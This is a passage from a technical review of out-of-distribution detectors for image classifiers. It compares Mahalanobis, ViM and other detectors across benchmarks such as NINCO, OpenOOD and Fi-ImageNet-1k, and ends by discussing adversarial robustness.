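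Müller and Hein recommend strong weight decay (the penalty on large weights) during pre-training and a low learning rate during fine-tuning. They suspect that weight decay gives the feature space a helpful structure and that a low learning rate preserves it. Skipping fine-tuning does not solve the problem, since networks with only ImageNet-21k pre-training had an FPR95 of roughly 40% at best on NINCO and 40% to 90% on the synthetic images.

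Results for CLIP are less consistent. Müller and Hein found that neither the Mahalanobis distance nor ViM improved on logit scores for their fine-tuned CLIP networks. In the NINCO comparison, however, ViM had a lower FPR95 than the energy term on two such networks (51.7% against 65.8%, and 56.9% against 69.7%). CLIP pre-training alone therefore does not determine whether feature-based detectors help, and details of the training probably matter too.

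The stage of training also affects the choice between the two Mahalanobis distances. On BEiTv2, another transformer, Janiak and colleagues measured an average FPR95 of 43.6% for the ordinary distance and 33.1% for the relative one with the version trained on ImageNet-21k. With the ImageNet-1k version, the difference nearly vanished, at 40.2% and 39.1%. They found the same pattern with the ViT.

### A ranking across 22 detectors

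In a study first released in November 2025, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested which families of detectors suit which networks. They trained VGG-13 networks from scratch and fine-tuned pre-trained ViTs on four datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. They also varied the training method for the VGG-13 networks, and ran each setting five times. They grouped six OOD datasets into near, middle and far by their distance from the training data in CLIP's feature space.

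Their main measure, AUGRC, is the share of inputs that a system accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all acceptance rates. They scored OOD inputs only against ID inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly. With this setup, AUGRC ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC on any one test set, so the results can be compared with other results in this field.

The statistical test works on ranks instead of raw scores.

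1. Rank the 22 detectors within each combination of dataset, training method and run.
2. Use a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would produce.
3. If they do, compare the detectors in pairs with Conover's test.
4. Report the leading group, in which no detector differs significantly from another.

The pairwise tests do not correct for the large number of comparisons. When Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier added a correction, the leading groups kept all their members and some gained more, so inclusion in a leading group is firmer evidence than exclusion from one.

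| OOD data | Frequent leaders on VGG-13 | Frequent leaders on ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Near | energy term, largest logit | no single family; includes PCA error, ViM and *Mahalanobis++* |
| Middle | CTM, fDBD, energy term | kernel PCA error |
| Far | CTM, fDBD, NNGuide | residual norm, ViM |

CTM uses the angle between a feature and the class means, fDBD uses the distance to the classifier's decision boundaries, and NNGuide weights the classifier's confidence by similarity to nearby training features. Kernel PCA error was in the leading group at middle distance for three of the four training sets. Splitting the data only into near and far would have hidden this result. For a ViT trained on CIFAR-100, the two-way split puts eight detectors in one far group, while the three-way split singles out kernel PCA error at middle distance and the residual norm and ViM at far distance.

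The ViTs were pre-trained and the VGG-13 networks were not, so the design cannot show whether architecture or pre-training explains why subspace detectors did better on the transformers and other detectors on the convolutional networks. The NINCO results favour pre-training, since ViM worked best on a pre-trained convolutional network and gained nothing on a ViT without pre-training.

### Projecting features before scoring

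The same study tested the effect of replacing each feature with its PCA reconstruction before another detector scores it. This discards the residual, so ViM would have no residual information to add to the logits, but it can help a detector for which the residual is mostly noise.

On VGG-13, projection onto one global subspace improved the Mahalanobis distance in 50 of 64 comparisons. It also helped CTM, fDBD and NNGuide in 70% to 80% of cases. Projection onto the subspace of the predicted class made CTM significantly worse. The gain for the Mahalanobis distance supports the view that the low-variance directions of these networks contribute more noise than signal. Even with projection, however, the Mahalanobis distance did not enter a leading group.

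On the ViTs, projection onto the predicted class's subspace most helped GradNorm, a gradient-based score, improving it in 25 of 32 comparisons. Projection onto a global subspace slightly improved the logit-based scores. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier suggest that a network close to neural collapse needs only a global subspace, while a fine-tuned ViT retains variation from pre-training that a class-specific subspace removes better. They call this explanation exploratory.

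They also tried to choose detectors from the geometry of a network alone. They trained a model on the VGG-13 networks to learn which detectors tend to lead at each degree of collapse, then used it to shortlist about eight detectors for each of a set of ResNet-18 networks. The best detector on the shortlist came 55% to 80% closer to the best one available than always using CTM did. The approach did not carry over to other kinds of network; on 47 ImageNet models, random shortlists of the same size did about as well.

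### Larger benchmarks and results from 2026

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, compared nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K and smaller datasets. No method performed best in every case. They set aside OOD images for tuning, which prevents the inflated results that come from tuning on the test data. For ImageNet, however, these images come from OpenImage-O, and the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the test sets, so methods with tunable settings may still have an advantage on that test set.

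For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets into near-OOD and far-OOD by how well existing detectors performed on them, so the near-OOD images are harder by definition. SSB-hard, one of the two near-OOD sets, has ID objects in some of its images, so even a detector that handled every image correctly would have an AUROC of only about 79% on it.

The benchmark includes a second task, full-spectrum detection, in which a detector must still accept ID objects in an unfamiliar style, such as a dog in a blurred photograph. The task was difficult for all the methods. It is especially relevant to subspace detectors because a residual can reflect a change of style as easily as a change of content.

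Scaling features to the same length has since made the Mahalanobis distance often the best detector on ImageNet. In the ImageNet tests by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, the scaled version, *Mahalanobis++*, was the best detector in 34% of cases and the unscaled distance in 6%. The benefit varies by network. *MahaVar* (2026), which proposes another Mahalanobis detector, reports results for a ResNet-50, a Swin transformer and a ViT. Scaling raised the average AUROC from 66.54% to 87.05% on one of these networks, but only from 87.08% to 88.29% on another.

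These leads are small on harder images. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) tests 21 post-hoc detectors on eight networks. It takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set, so they share the origin and style of the ID images. *Mahalanobis++* or its relative version had the lowest FPR95 on six of the networks. ViM was best on a linear classifier trained on DINOv2 features, with 68.7%. The lowest FPR95 overall was 64.4%, from relative *Mahalanobis++* on a DINOv3 network with seven billion parameters, so even the best combination accepted most of the OOD images. On a ResNet-50, no detector did better than 80.2%. The best detector led by less than three points on both the DINOv3 network and the ResNet-50. Using a larger network helped more than using a better detector.

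Results on medical images are also mixed. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one benchmark in which no detector beat the top softmax probability across all sources of error, and another, OpenMIBOOD, in which feature-based detectors led. The benchmarks define failure differently. The first also counts a classifier's mistakes on familiar kinds of image, and the softmax probability is a natural measure of those. In Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's own data, softmax-based scores were also best at predicting ordinary misclassifications.

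### Deliberately altered inputs

None of these benchmarks use images altered to defeat the detector being tested. A robustness test measures how far performance falls on such images. It limits how much each image can change, such as by a maximum difference per pixel, searches within that limit for the version the detector handles worst, and reports AUROC or FPR95 on the results.

Some tests search for changes to ID images that make the classifier mislabel them, then check whether the detector flags the altered images. Lee and colleagues tuned their Mahalanobis detector on images of this kind. Success on such images is weak evidence that a detector can withstand changes aimed at the detector itself, which make an OOD image look familiar or a familiar one look strange. A poor result proves a weakness, but a good result may only mean that the search was too weak to find the worst image. A mathematical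 bound that covers every change within the limit gives a stronger guarantee.

A detector that works on features cannot distinguish two images with the same feature, because it gives them the same score. The region of feature space it accepts can also extend far beyond the ID data, as it does for ViM at (3, 20, 0.1) in the running example.

A high benchmark score is therefore no evidence that a detector is secure. The score measures average performance on a fixed collection of images, while an adversary can search for a single input that the detector accepts. Detectors that score well can fail even on unaltered images. On the pre-trained ViT, ViM was among the better detectors of unfamiliar photographs but accepted every plain white image. The Mahalanobis distance with the same kind of network was the best combination on NINCO, but it would accept almost any unaltered photograph of a Galápagos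 fur seal.
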